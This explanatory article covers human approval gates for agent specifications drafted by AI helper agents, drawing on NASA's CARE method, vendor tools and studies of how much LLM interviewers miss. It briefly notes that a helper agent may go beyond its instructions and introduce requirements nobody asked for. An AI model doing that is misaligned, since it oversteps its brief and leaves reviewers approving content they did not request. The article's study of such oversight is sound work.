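# Human review at stage gates when AI helper agents draft agent specifications

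## Agent specifications, helper agents and approval gates

A stage gate is a point in a project where named people must approve a piece of work before the next phase begins. Engineers and product managers have used gates for decades. Teams that build AI agents now apply them to a newer kind of document, the written agent specification, because a second AI system may have interviewed the experts and written the draft. At the gate, people make the final decision about what is true in the field where the agent will work and what the agent must never do.

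### What an agent is and what its specification contains

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools, whereas a plain chatbot gives one answer to each question. The agent takes a goal, chooses an action such as a database query or a web search, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model, control code and tools together as a software system. On that view, someone has to state what the system should do before anyone can check whether it does.

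*Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)*, a NASA technical memorandum (Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian, 2026), describes an agent that helps researchers find Earth science data. A researcher explains in ordinary words what data a study needs. The agent turns the explanation into queries to the Common Metadata Repository, NASA's catalogue of Earth science datasets, and returns the identifiers of candidate datasets for the researcher to inspect. It may have to decide whether to ask a question or search at once, or recover from a failed query.

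The agent specification, not the language model, determines how the agent should make those choices for this particular job. It consists of the documents that state what the agent should do, know, use and avoid, and which tests it must pass. Each document that people can review separately is an artifact, such as a list of tools or a set of guardrails (the rules for when the agent must refuse, ask or hand over to a person).

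Ramachandran and colleagues divide the content into four parts:

- **Interaction policy** covers how the agent interprets a request, breaks it into steps and handles uncertainty. For the dataset agent this includes when to ask a clarifying question.
- **Domain grounding** fixes which knowledge counts as authoritative: terms, assumptions, data formats, criteria for a decision.
- **Tool orchestration** lists the tools, the purpose of each, and what the agent does about errors, retries and partial results.
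- **Evaluation** defines success from the user's point of view and supplies realistic test questions. It also lets the team notice when a new model or a changed tool has made the agent worse.

The parts depend on one another. An agent can call the right tool under the wrong policy, or have the right facts but ignore them in its answer.

Instructions in everyday use tend to be less complete than this scheme. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 instruction files for coding agents from 1,925 open-source projects. One file had 21 lines, and another had 329 lines in 74 sections. In their content analysis, 75.9% of files gave test procedures and 14.8% covered security. Research on building agents is also uneven. Ge and colleagues found that testing made up the largest share of the contributions they classified. The smallest share was for requirements, the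 stage at which a team works out what the agent should do.

### Experts, developers and helper agents

Different people hold the knowledge that belongs in a specification. A subject-matter expert can judge whether a statement about the domain is true, and the expert's role is to "provide domain authority" (NASA IMPACT, *AI Agents for Science*). A developer builds the agent and knows what its tools can do and what limits them, including input formats, quotas and permissions. For example, an Earth scientist may see at once that a dataset is wrong for a study but not know whether the catalogue can filter on the property that makes it wrong. A developer who has read all the catalogue's technical documentation may still not realise that the property matters.

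Much of what experts know is also habit. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that experts check constraints and verify intermediate results without saying so. An expert who writes the specification alone is therefore likely to leave out these habitual steps, which are the ones that most need to be written down for a language model.

Writing this knowledge down takes many rounds of questions, and the memorandum treats that translation as the central bottleneck in building agents. It proposes a helper agent, a language-model assistant that questions the experts and developers and writes the specification documents for the agent they are building, the target agent. The helper agent does not serve the target agent's users. Its work includes elicitation (drawing out what experts know and need by asking them questions), normalising (rewriting the answers into one template and vocabulary) and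 proposing revisions, which people accept, modify or reject.

Ramachandran and colleagues list the ability to summarise an expert's intent accurately "without introducing new requirements" among the minimum capabilities for helper agents. The memorandum contains no measurement of how often NASA's own helper agents did this.

### Helper agents in use

Many programmers already have access to a simple helper agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts every session by reading CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, such as build commands, conventions and "always do X" rules. When a user types /init, Claude examines the project's repository of code and documents and writes a first version of the file from the commands and conventions it finds. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the coding agent Codex has a command of the same name that generates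 a scaffold for a file called AGENTS.md.

By default, /init reads the code without asking the user questions, so it can recover only what the code reveals. An optional mode, which is closer to a full helper agent, explores the repository, asks follow-up questions to fill the gaps, and shows the user a proposal before writing any file. Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files* advises users to treat the generated file as "a starting point, not a finished product". Anthropic also warns that Claude treats the file as context, not as enforced configuration. A prohibition written there influences the agent but does not reliably block the action, so a team that needs that guarantee has to use a separate mechanism.

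DataRobot, a company that sells a platform for building AI systems, has a helper agent for building agents of any kind. DataRobot's *Agent Assist* explains that the product takes a user from an idea to a deployed agent through one specification file, agent_spec.md. The assistant asks about purpose, technical needs and business matters such as tone and escalation (handing a case to a human). It limits itself to about two rounds of questions, then proposes a draft and revises it with the user. DataRobot's *Agent specification reference* lists the file's fields as the language model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that define role, tone and constraints), the tools, sample queries and the user interface. The sample queries come without expected answers, so the file covers much less of the evaluation part than the NASA scheme does.

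DataRobot's documentation page *Workflows and prompting* includes a short example conversation in which a user wants a customer support agent for an online shop. The assistant asks questions, and the user answers that the agent should handle order status, returns and product questions, will need the order database and product catalogue, and should escalate billing and refund requests. The assistant then writes the specification.

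But a customer who returns a pair of shoes usually wants a refund. Somebody at the shop knows the policy, but the conversation never establishes whether the agent should deal with that customer or pass the case on. A real session would probably go further than a documentation example, but a reviewer of the draft still has to notice this sort of gap. It is easy to miss because each of the user's statements is sensible when read alone.

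DataRobot offers a simulation of the agent before anyone writes code. The user plays a customer and watches which tools the agent selects. Instead of running the tools, a language model invents plausible return values from their descriptions. The simulation can expose a missing or badly chosen tool. It has no access to the shop's actual data or rules, so a false statement about refunds would go unnoticed unless the user recognised it as false.

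These products differ in when a person sees the text. Claude Code's optional mode presents its proposal first. CARTO's *Agent Config Assistant*, a similar feature in a mapping and data-analysis product, fills in the configuration form as the conversation proceeds. DataRobot tells users that they can review the specification with stakeholders or edit it by hand, which makes review optional, whereas a stage gate requires it.

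### How one error reaches both the prompt and the tests

Mistakes in a specification matter more than those in most documents because so much else is derived from it. In the NASA procedure, a helper agent generates the target agent's prompt from the approved artifacts, and the same experts and helper agents produce the requirements for the tests.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the specification sets the limit at 60. The prompt then instructs the agent to accept a return on day 45. Whoever writes the test cases from the specification also records acceptance on day 45 as the correct answer. The agent accepts the return and passes, because the test measures only whether its behavior matches the specification.

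Omissions also carry over into the prompt and the test set. If no helper agent asks about embargoed data and no expert mentions it, the prompt contains no rule about it and the test set contains no question about it. Ramachandran and colleagues describe such failure modes as "unspecified and therefore untested", and they warn that experts' or developers' weaknesses can spread into artifacts, prompts and evaluation even when a team follows the process.

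Tests from an independent source can expose mistakes in a specification. For the dataset agent, experts wrote 43 questions based on published research papers and listed the datasets that a good answer should include. These questions can show that the agent finds the wrong data, regardless of what is in the specification. They are less useful for checking prohibitions, because questions about finding data seldom test what the agent must refuse to do. Much therefore depends on whether a person reads the draft and notices mistakes in the prohibitions.

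### From software inspection to stage gates

Software teams have long inspected documents for errors. Michael Fagan moved from hardware to software development at IBM in 1971. In hardware, where a mistake in silicon meant scrapped parts, he had formed teams of engineers to examine designs after testing and before production, and they found many defects that the tests had missed. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, recalls that his new colleagues treated a requirements specification as complete once the responsible people had signed it. They often signed because the deadline had arrived, and "rarely with a clear understanding of the contents".

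Fagan presented his alternative, the inspection, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Each stage of work had exit criteria that the product had to meet before the stage counted as finished. A team of about four people, each with a set role, studied the document individually and then met. One of them paraphrased it piece by piece while the group looked only for errors, leaving solutions for later. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, made sure afterwards that the authors had resolved every problem. If they had reworked more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan also had teams inspect test plans to find gaps in test coverage.

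The economic argument was that errors cost 10 to 100 times less to correct early in development than late. That ratio comes from IBM programming projects of the 1970s and shouldn't be applied to agents, though it seems plausible that their errors also cost less to correct early. Fagan also reported on a business program at the insurer Aetna, where inspections found 82% of all errors discovered by six months into use. Most of the logic errors were omissions from the design rather than mistakes in it.

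Fagan defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents expected or previously specified results. Reviewers can check code against its specification, but they need another standard to check the specification itself. For an agent specification, that standard is largely the experts' knowledge.

Gates between phases come from project management. NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) divided major research and development projects into defined phases so that managers had an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit themselves. Robert Cooper, a business scholar at McMaster University in Canada, coined the term "stage-gate", which first appeared in print in 1988. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (1994), he counts NASA's 1960s process as the first generation of such systems.

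In Cooper's version, described in *The Stage-Gate Model*, a project team brings agreed deliverables to each gate, and senior managers judge them against set criteria. The outcome is go, kill, hold or recycle. These managers control the money and staff for the next stage, and they decide whether the project deserves more of both. A gate on an agent specification also sits between phases, but its reviewers ask a question more like Fagan's, which is whether anything in the document is wrong or missing.

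### The CARE memorandum

In the NASA memorandum of January 2026, Ramachandran and colleagues combined gates with helper agents under the name CARE. CARE resembles the older methods of Fagan and Cooper in substance, but they cite neither and acknowledge only a general debt to requirements engineering and participatory design. CARE has five phases, from scope to benchmarking. At the gates, experts and developers jointly review, correct and approve the artifacts, and a failed review can send the team back to an earlier phase.

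Approval gates are meant to ensure that "domain truth, safety constraints, and implementation feasibility remain human-owned". Domain truth here means the facts, terms and decision rules that count as correct in the target agent's field. A safety constraint states what the agent must always or never do to prevent harm. Content is human-owned when only named people may decide, change and approve it, and they are accountable for it.

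CARE defines its gates by who gives approval. The memorandum doesn't prescribe a moderator, reading time or a record of errors found, all of which Fagan considered part of reviewing. A team could therefore meet the definition with signatures given just to meet a deadline, which Fagan complained about at IBM. A review is superficial if it ends in approval without an examination that could have revealed an error. Ramachandran and colleagues warn that if reviews become superficial, a team may improve whatever its benchmark makes visible and leave critical failures in real use untested.

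NASA has continued to use the method. In an August lecture, Ramasubramanian (2026) listed ten specialised science agents to date, including agents for searching planetary data and Earth science code. The published test covers only the dataset agent, which the team compared with a simpler agent that had the same language model and the same access to the catalogue. On the 43 expert questions, the CARE agent's first five results contained on average 27.2% of the expected datasets, against 20.2% for the simpler agent. When only the top result was counted, the simpler agent did better, by 9.7% to 7.8%. With 43 questions, differences of this size are weak evidence in either direction. On 621 machine-generated questions, each with a single correct dataset, the CARE agent put that dataset first 71.7% of the time and the simpler agent 69.1%. None of these results isolates the effect of the gates,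 because the two agents differed in their whole design and the team published no count of the errors that reviewers corrected or let through.

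## How a draft passes through the gates

In each of CARE's five phases, a helper agent questions the experts and developers on a set range of subjects and writes their answers into short files in Markdown, a plain-text format that people can read without special software. The two groups review these files at the gate.

Another agent from the NASA team is a good example because *Agents for Earth Science* (Ramasubramanian, 2026) describes its finished design in detail. A user types a request such as "flood map for Houston, Aug 30 2017". The agent looks up the place, finds satellite images for the date and runs an image-analysis model on them. It maps only floods, burn scars and crop types.

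### What happens in each phase

CARE starts by defining the agent's scope. The helper agent asks who the users are, how much they know, what steps they follow now, where they get stuck, which decisions they would never delegate and what they would call success. It writes a scope file from the answers. The mapping agent's scope has three tasks, and detecting deforestation is not one of them. Once the experts and developers approve the scope, the team can start collecting details.

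Phase 2 covers tools, context and output format, in that order. Ramachandran and colleagues put it before the design of the agent's reasoning, because nobody can specify what an agent should do without knowing what actions and information it has available. The helper agent asks about the tools' inputs and outputs, quotas, permissions and security rules, and writes an inventory with notes on each one. The mapping agent has seven tools, including one that turns a place name into coordinates and one that checks for images and cloud cover.

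The context questions cover what the target agent may look up, how it should search, and what it may summarise or remember. The answers become files of domain knowledge, with an index of when to read each one. The output file sets the format of an answer, the sources it must cite, and what the agent does when data are incomplete. It can also list cases in which the agent should withhold a final answer and ask the user to think. Once these files are approved, the team can decide how the agent should behave.

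That is the work of phase 3, which produces the reasoning policy and the guardrails. For the guardrails, the helper agent asks which actions to forbid, which subjects are sensitive (such as embargoed data or human subjects), what the agent must never guess and when a person has to take over. For the reasoning policy, it asks how the agent should break up a task, choose a tool, compare results and deal with uncertainty. Experts validated a table of guardrail actions for the mapping agent. Under these guardrails, the agent refuses harmful requests. If a check finds invented claims in an answer, the agent removes them, or refuses to answer if it can't. The team may design the prompt only after this gate, so the gate is the main chance to correct a safety constraint before it enters the target agent's instructions.

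Ramachandran and colleagues list no interview questions for phase 4 because they treat the prompt as a translation of what people have already approved. The helper agent writes the prompt from the earlier files and a published catalogue of prompt patterns, and adds rules for choosing tools and retrying failed calls. The mapping agent's prompt is a file called agents.md, which the software passes to the language model word for word, so an expert who can't read program code can review the same text that guides the agent. The mapping agent opens the other approved files when it needs them. Benchmarking can begin once the prompt is approved.

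In phase 5, the helper agent asks the experts for realistic scenarios, expected outputs, scoring rules, known kinds of failure, pass marks and sources that could supply test questions. The artifact is a list of requirements for the benchmark, which a separate workflow builds after approval. NASA IMPACT adds a later gate, where a lead expert reviews whether the agent is ready for use after it has passed its benchmark and guardrail checks. That reviewer can look at what the agent does, which may reveal problems with a rule that seemed harmless in the draft.

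### One artifact at its gate

A review of the mapping agent's reasoning policy serves as an example here. The rules that remain after the review come from the finished design, but the drafts and objections are invented.

Satellite images are often cloudy. Suppose the helper agent drafts a rule telling the agent to use the nearest clear image when there is none for the requested date. The expert objects that floodwater can drain away within days, so an image from two weeks later might show dry ground and the agent would report no flood. The expert changes the rule so that the agent may only use images taken within three days of the requested date and must tell the user about the substitution. The developer then checks that the imagery tool returns the date and cloud cover of each image, since the agent couldn't follow the rule without them.

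The helper agent presents the new wording as a diff, which shows the old lines and the new ones. Suppose it also proposes that the agent being specified explain what caused the flood. The expert rejects this because that agent is supposed to report detections and statistics and leave scientific conclusions to people.

Crop maps need clear images from three well-spaced dates, but the tool inventory from phase 2 might describe a search that covers only one date. If so, the policy fails the gate because it depends on something the tool may not be able to do. The team goes back to the tool step, finds out what the search can do, and either corrects the inventory or asks for a better tool. The helper agent still has the approved files from earlier phases as context, so the experts don't have to repeat the whole interview. The agent redrafts the policy, and work on the prompt can start once the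 expert and the developer have both approved it.

A review like this depends on the helper agent. Ramachandran and colleagues require at least four abilities:

- It summarises what the expert means accurately, without adding requirements.
- It asks clarifying questions that suit the current phase when information is missing or inconsistent.
- It drafts and edits concise Markdown files with consistent templates and terms.
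- It proposes specific revisions that people can accept, modify or reject.

Ramasubramanian told workshop participants that the interviewer "elicits; it does not advise". A prompt can't guarantee this restraint. Southampton RSG's *Process-based Approach to Agentic Development*, a university course, includes a sample prompt for a helper agent that gathers software requirements. The prompt prohibits expanding the scope and requires the agent to list its assumptions separately from confirmed facts. According to the course materials, the agent may go outside its instructions anyway. Even so, a separate list of assumptions is useful at a gate because it lets reviewers see at least some of what the agent supplied on its own. CARE's minimum requirements don't include such a list, but adding one would take very little work.

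### Why the files have a history

CARE teams keep both the artifacts and the helper agents' prompts under version control, using software such as Git to store every revision. NASA IMPACT's *CARE-iESO-Agent* is a repository for designing a chatbot for Worldview, NASA's viewer for satellite imagery. It has a folder for each CARE phase and a changelog. If the target agent starts failing a test it used to pass, the team can look for the edit that came just before.

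A model provider can change a model while the team's files stay the same. The target agent may then follow its guardrails less closely, and the helper agent may draft differently. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore recommend sending artifacts through the gates again from time to time.

Teams need to keep a version history of the helper agents' prompts because the prompts affect which questions the experts are asked. In the Southampton course, for example, the instructor asks a coding assistant to create the requirements agent and requests four sections in its documents: assumptions, user stories, success metrics and out-of-scope items. The assistant's definition includes only the first three in its output format. Southampton RSG restores the missing section in an improved version. A team that kept only the finished requirements documents might notice that none of them listed any exclusions,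 but it would struggle to find out why.

Version history can show who changed a line and when, and a team can record approvals alongside it, but these records can't prove that the person who approved the line had read it.

### What CARE leaves open

The CARE memorandum gives reviewers no set reading time, no checklist and no procedure for resolving disagreements. *Design with CARE* (Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian) gives the expert authority over the domain and the developer authority over implementation. This settles the easy cases. For example, an expert can overrule a developer about how fast floodwater drains. But suppose the expert wants the agent to check every claim against measurements from weather stations, and the developer thinks this would make the agent too slow to be useful. Both are acting within their authority, and since both must approve the file, either can block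 it. CARE has no rule for breaking the deadlock. The person with less time or less seniority may give in, and the approved file would look the same as if they had agreed.

It isn't entirely clear who approves a draft. In the memorandum, only people do, but NASA IMPACT's project page describes each phase as "gated by joint SME / developer / agent approval" (SME stands for subject-matter expert). This wording is probably loose, since the same page describes helper agents proposing revisions for human approval. A team that took it literally would count the agent that wrote the draft among its approvers.

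CARE doesn't make anyone responsible for comparing the artifacts with one another, either. Under the mapping agent's guardrail table, the agent should respond to an out-of-scope request by asking the user to choose floods, burn scars or crops. Elsewhere in the same lecture, Ramasubramanian describes the agent as refusing such requests and explaining why. The slides may just paraphrase the rule loosely, and most users would hardly notice the difference, but anyone writing a test for the rule has to decide whether a refusal passes. CARE also has no rule about which later artifacts need fresh approval when a team changes an earlier one.

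CARE also doesn't measure how good the reviews are. In its own software engineering handbook, NASA asks teams that use AI systems to measure human oversight, for example by how often people override the system and how long they spend on the task. A CARE team could collect similar figures at each gate, but a low rate of changes might mean either that the drafts were good or that nobody looked closely.

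### Other designs in which agents draft and people approve

Several other 2026 proposals combine agent-written documents with human approval. They cover software in general, so their specifications usually describe a program instead of an AI agent, but some of their rules would fill gaps in CARE.

*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a four-phase process. People and an agent work out the intent in a structured dialogue, the team turns it into a formal specification, agents write the code, and independent checks compare the code with the specification. A person must sign off before release. The specification has its own gate, with four criteria. It should cover edge cases and failures, contain no contradictions, allow only one reading of each requirement, and link every requirement to a test. Reviewers at a CARE gate have no such list. Nguyen and Nguyen include how to score a specification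 on these criteria among their open questions.

They also don't want the model family that wrote or repaired the tests to be able to release software without an independent check, such as human approval. CARE has human approval, but its helper agents work on both the guardrails and the test requirements, so a blind spot in the underlying model could affect both.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful ideas for handling disagreements and unclear rules. When an agent reaches a point that the specification doesn't settle, it stops and sends a person a question with the options and their consequences. The team records the answer with the specification so nobody has to ask again. If the specification and the product differ, the team must either rebuild the product or openly amend the specification, and may not quietly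 edit one to match the other. A CARE team could record disputes between experts and developers in the same way, although Díaz and colleagues don't discuss that use.

Díaz and colleagues would also vary the amount of review with the risk. In their example, routine updates to software libraries need no approval, while any change to the login system needs an approved plan and a review at each step. For an agent specification, this would mean spending more time reviewing guardrails than output formats. They worked largely from industry reports and other sources that had not been peer reviewed, and they present the benefits of their approach as predictions.

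Zigler (2026), in *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, describes something closer to one person's working method, with three phases of preparation before any coding. The person first writes down background knowledge. Next, an agent proposes details of the specification, and the person accepts, rejects or modifies them in a dialogue until the specification is settled. Finally, the person divides the work into small tasks. At a five-hour hackathon in January 2026, Zigler spent about two hours preparing this way and produced ten planning documents and 64 task records. Four agents then built a teaching platform in parallel, and its structure needed no rework during deployment.

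Zigler was both the expert and the developer, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence for preparation and no evidence about joint approval. The background material included about twenty minutes of free dictation on how people learn. This is still worth copying, because an expert who talks freely can bring up things that a helper agent would never think to ask about.

### Do gates bring back slow development?

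Critics could reasonably call this process a return to waterfall development. In textbook waterfall, a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code, with a sign-off between each. From the 2000s, many teams moved to short cycles of building and feedback because long specifications went out of date before the software existed and teams found mistakes late. The objection is stronger for AI agents because it is hard to predict how a language model will act on a written rule, and at the phase 3 gate people approve rules that nobody has yet tried in a prompt.

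Nguyen and Nguyen accept the comparison and argue for a faster waterfall. If agents can build from a specification in hours, it has little time to become outdated, and a team can revise it often and in smaller pieces. They also point out that Winston Royce, whose 1970 paper became the source of the textbook model, wanted prototypes and feedback between stages. CARE's returns to earlier phases follow the same idea. Díaz and colleagues reply similarly. In their cycle, people refine a light specification for each change before an agent carries it out, so the team still works in short rounds.

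Zigler disputes the premise that redoing work takes little effort, writing that agents "cannot iterate cheaply without expensive re-generation". The two sides seem to mean different kinds of work. A helper agent can rewrite a paragraph of a specification with almost no effort, but rebuilding and retesting everything that depends on the paragraph takes more. If so, that is a reason to find the mistake at the gate.

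The bigger weakness in the reply is that lowering the cost of drafting doesn't reduce the time it takes to read the draft. Nguyen and Nguyen's cost example budgets four hours of a human architect's time for a module based on a specification of about 1,000 pages. If those hours include reading the specification, the architect has about 14 seconds a page. The figures are Nguyen and Nguyen's own estimates and not very careful ones, since the listed costs of $400 and $600 add up to more than the stated total of about $600.

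Some evidence from code review suggests that reading becomes the bottleneck. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption coincided with a 98% increase in accepted code changes and a 91% increase in review time. This is a correlation and concerns code, not specifications, but a CARE team is likely to face the same problem because every return to an earlier phase produces another draft for the same few experts.

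Ramasubramanian answers part of the objection by limiting CARE to specialised agents that people will use repeatedly, where mistakes matter and much of the knowledge is in experts' heads. For a one-off question, an ordinary chat model is enough. A team that doesn't yet know whether a task is feasible should "prototype freely first" and add the gates afterwards. The experts will then see a rough version of the agent at work before anyone asks them to approve its rules.

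## What is left out when a helper agent asks the questions

At a gate, experts review a document based on the answers to a helper agent's questions. Ramachandran and colleagues call the coverage of those questions "a first-order risk" and rely on the artifacts and gates to manage it, but they didn't measure how much their helper agents left out. The closest evidence comes from requirements engineering, where researchers have tested language models as interviewers. Those interviews were about websites, booking software and consumer apps, and mostly involved students or simulated users, so the numbers may not hold for agent specifications.

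### From the first question to the last

Suppose a helper agent interviews an Earth scientist about how the dataset agent should choose data. One satellite dataset comes in two versions, a quick one for emergencies and a corrected one for research. The scientist studies long-term trends and always ignores the quick version without thinking about it.

The helper agent begins with a set of topics to cover. If these include search terms and file formats but not versions, the scientist's habit in choosing versions will come up only by luck. Even with the right topic, the opening question may be too generic. If the agent asks "How do you choose a dataset?", the scientist could truthfully answer that it depends on the variable, the region and the period, without mentioning versions. A good follow-up would be more concrete, such as showing the scientist two versions and asking which one they would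 reject. The agent's summary of the answer may then lose a detail or change the meaning. Any topic the agent hasn't reached when it decides to stop stays out of the draft unless somebody brings it up later.

The scientist's habit is tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, note that experts can become less aware of their own thinking as their skill grows. Builders of expert systems faced this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. *BC Protocol* (2026) lists some of their methods, including having the expert think aloud during a task or reconstruct a past decision made under pressure. Both start from actual work, so the expert doesn't have to know beforehand what is worth mentioning. A helper agent could similarly ask the scientist to talk through a real search.

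*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes relying less on experts' explanations. Instead, a language model studies experts' decisions and writes down the knowledge that seems to lie behind them. This might reveal the preference for corrected data. It seems less promising for prohibitions, because a record of decisions may contain little evidence of what experts would never consider doing.

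### How much the interviewers find out

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built LLMREI, an interviewing chatbot that runs on GPT-4o. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played a client who wanted software for a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts. One version had a three-sentence prompt, and the other had a longer prompt with detailed interview guidelines. With the short prompt, LLMREI fully elicited 60.94% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.76%. The longer prompt did no better, and two of the eight salon requirements never came up in its interviews.

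This was an easy test, because the participants had just read a description of their client's needs and little of what they had to say was tacit. LLMREI still failed to elicit about a quarter of it. It isn't clear that a person would have done better. Korn and colleagues found that LLMREI made about as many common interviewer mistakes as trained students did in 18 interviews, but they didn't compare the share of requirements each elicited.

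LLMREI also tended to finish quickly when an interviewee seemed short of time or interest, skipping the closing summary and the question about who else to consult. Finishing early is polite, but a helper agent's interviewees are often busy experts, and the team needs the full interview even when one of them sounds impatient.

Language models did much worse in ReqElicitGym, a test environment that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) present in *REQELICITGYM*. It contains 101 website projects, each with a short initial request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports. Annotators had held back 632 details from the full descriptions, about six per project. The interviewing model could ask one question at a time, for up to 20 turns, and another language model played the user. These are the results when the models asked their questions without reasoning first:

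| Model | Average turns | Hidden requirements found |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% |

DeepSeek found about two hidden requirements per project, and Claude Opus 4.5 found about one for every two projects. Most models stopped asking questions long before the turn limit. Stopping early can't fully explain the missed requirements, because GPT-5.2 used nearly every turn and found only 13%. Hardly any model asked about visual style, and all of them found about 1% or less of the requirements in that category. Reasoning before each question made the questioning more efficient but didn't reliably uncover more requirements. When DeepSeek reasoned, it stopped after about six turns instead of eleven, and the share of hidden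 requirements it found fell to 19%.

These results are so much lower than LLMREI's partly because the simulated user never volunteers anything, whereas real people often do. When Jin and colleagues replayed 33 real interviews, the simulated user stayed silent in 13% of the cases where a real user had revealed a requirement. An expert who talks freely would probably make up for some of the questions the helper agent fails to ask, but one who answers only what is asked is closer to the simulation. The models date from 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

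### Good questions can still leave gaps

The wording of individual questions doesn't seem to be the main problem. Shen and colleagues used transcripts of 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. In their first experiment, GPT-4o read a conversation up to a given point and wrote the next question with minimal guidance. Online raters scored 20 of these questions, and a separate group scored the ones the trained interviewers had asked. GPT-4o's questions averaged about 0.2 points higher for relevance, clarity and informativeness on a six-point scale, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

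In the second experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each received the description of a common mistake and wrote a question that avoided it. The mistakes included failing to draw out tacit knowledge and accepting an unclear answer. Raters preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs, or 68%. This suggests that guidance on mistakes is worth including in a helper agent's prompt. But the raters were internet users judging one question at a time, and nobody answered the questions, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's questions would have uncovered more information.

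GPT-4o had more trouble when it had to avoid all 14 mistakes on the list at once. Only one question in 30 was free of them, according to GPT-4o's own marking. Its most common mistake was failing to consider alternatives, which occurred in 73% of the questions. The analyst found the same mistake in all 30 of the human interviewers' original questions. This is a serious gap for an agent specification, because asking what else might happen is a good way to find a missing exception.

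Studies of whole interviews found similar results. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), chat interviews led by AI and by people produced equally relevant answers. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific, 3.8 against 3.6 on a five-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant and the study was too small to rule out a larger one. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 13 of 66 respondents complained of repetitive questions and nine complained of superficiality. When time is short, each repeated question takes the place of one on a new topic.

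Interviewers also have to choose between depth and breadth. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared two groups of human interviewers. The 21 people in one group had no interview training but used an AI-written script and a live display of the topics covered. The 22 in the other group had training and wrote their own scripts. The AI-assisted group asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.43 against 1.15) but covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5). Because the groups differed in both training and AI help, the study can't separate their effects.

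The way the system selected topics may have narrowed the AI-assisted interviews. Before writing the script, it dropped topics that the interviewer had marked as unfamiliar and kept the seven or eight most familiar ones. This makes it easier to hold a fluent conversation, but it would be a poor rule for a helper agent, because developers are unlikely to notice gaps themselves in topics they don't know well.

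### Giving the interviewer a map

Experienced analysts often have a mental list of things to ask about. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, turned such a list into an ontology, here a tree of the subjects that website requirements usually cover. Experts set interaction, content and style as the three main branches, and a language model then filled in the smaller ones from sample project descriptions. The interaction branch, for example, might include a branch for search, with separate slots for filters and sorting rules. Each slot comes with a possible question.

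The interviewing agent, OntoAgent, first ranks the branches by how well they match the user's request. On each turn it picks the most relevant unexplored slot, asks about it and marks it as confirmed or rejected. If the user doesn't want a login, OntoAgent drops the remaining questions about logins. After a run of questions about a branch produces nothing new, it asks whether the user has anything else to say about that branch, and removes it if not.

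On the 101 ReqElicitGym projects, OntoAgent found 69% of the hidden requirements, compared with 52% for prompting with a list of mistakes, 39% for LLMREI's short prompt and 13% for a plain model. Adding the tree alone raised the plain model's share to 41%, and better ordering and pruning accounted for the rest of the gain. The share of style requirements found rose from under 1% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.5 found 63% of the hidden requirements with OntoAgent's method, up from 8% without it. The models were evidently able to ask about most of these subjects but didn't do so without help.

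However, the test favours OntoAgent, because the tree's three main branches are the same categories that ReqElicitGym uses to sort its hidden requirements, and the sample projects come from the training half of the same collection. The figures for the plain model, supposedly GPT-5.1, match those published earlier for GPT-5.2, so the comparison may mix two models. In a trial with six people, OntoAgent scored 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, against 5.11 for the best alternative. That is encouraging, but websites are a familiar kind of product, and a team building a specialised science agent might have no comparable collection of past specifications to learn from.

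Pruning would also need care in an agent specification. A helper agent can reasonably stop asking about colours when a user has no more preferences. But if it asks an expert "Are there any other safety constraints?" and drops the subject after a "no", it relies on the expert to remember the sort of thing that people forget to mention.

### Why an omission can pass the gate

A missing rule is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, because everything on the page may be correct. If the dataset agent's policy is to match the variable, region and period, the scientist will agree with all of it. To notice the omission, the scientist has to remember the habit of ignoring quick data without any reminder in the document. In CARE, the experts who answered the questions also review the result, so they can easily forget at the gate what they forgot in the interview.

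Language models acting as reviewers are worse at catching omissions than at catching added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models medical notes with transcripts of the consultations and tested whether they scored a flawed note below its correct version. Across eight ways of setting up the review, the models did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the note contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. A team therefore shouldn't expect a second helper agent to find the first one's omissions just by reading the draft.

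The evidence on human reviewers is less clear. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. Fagan's inspectors at Aetna also found many omissions, though they could compare a design with its specification. So people may not be especially bad at noticing missing content. But a topic that nobody raised is missing from both the interview transcript and the draft, so a reviewer has only memory to check against. None of these studies tests that situation, which is the most important one here.

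### Making the blanks visible

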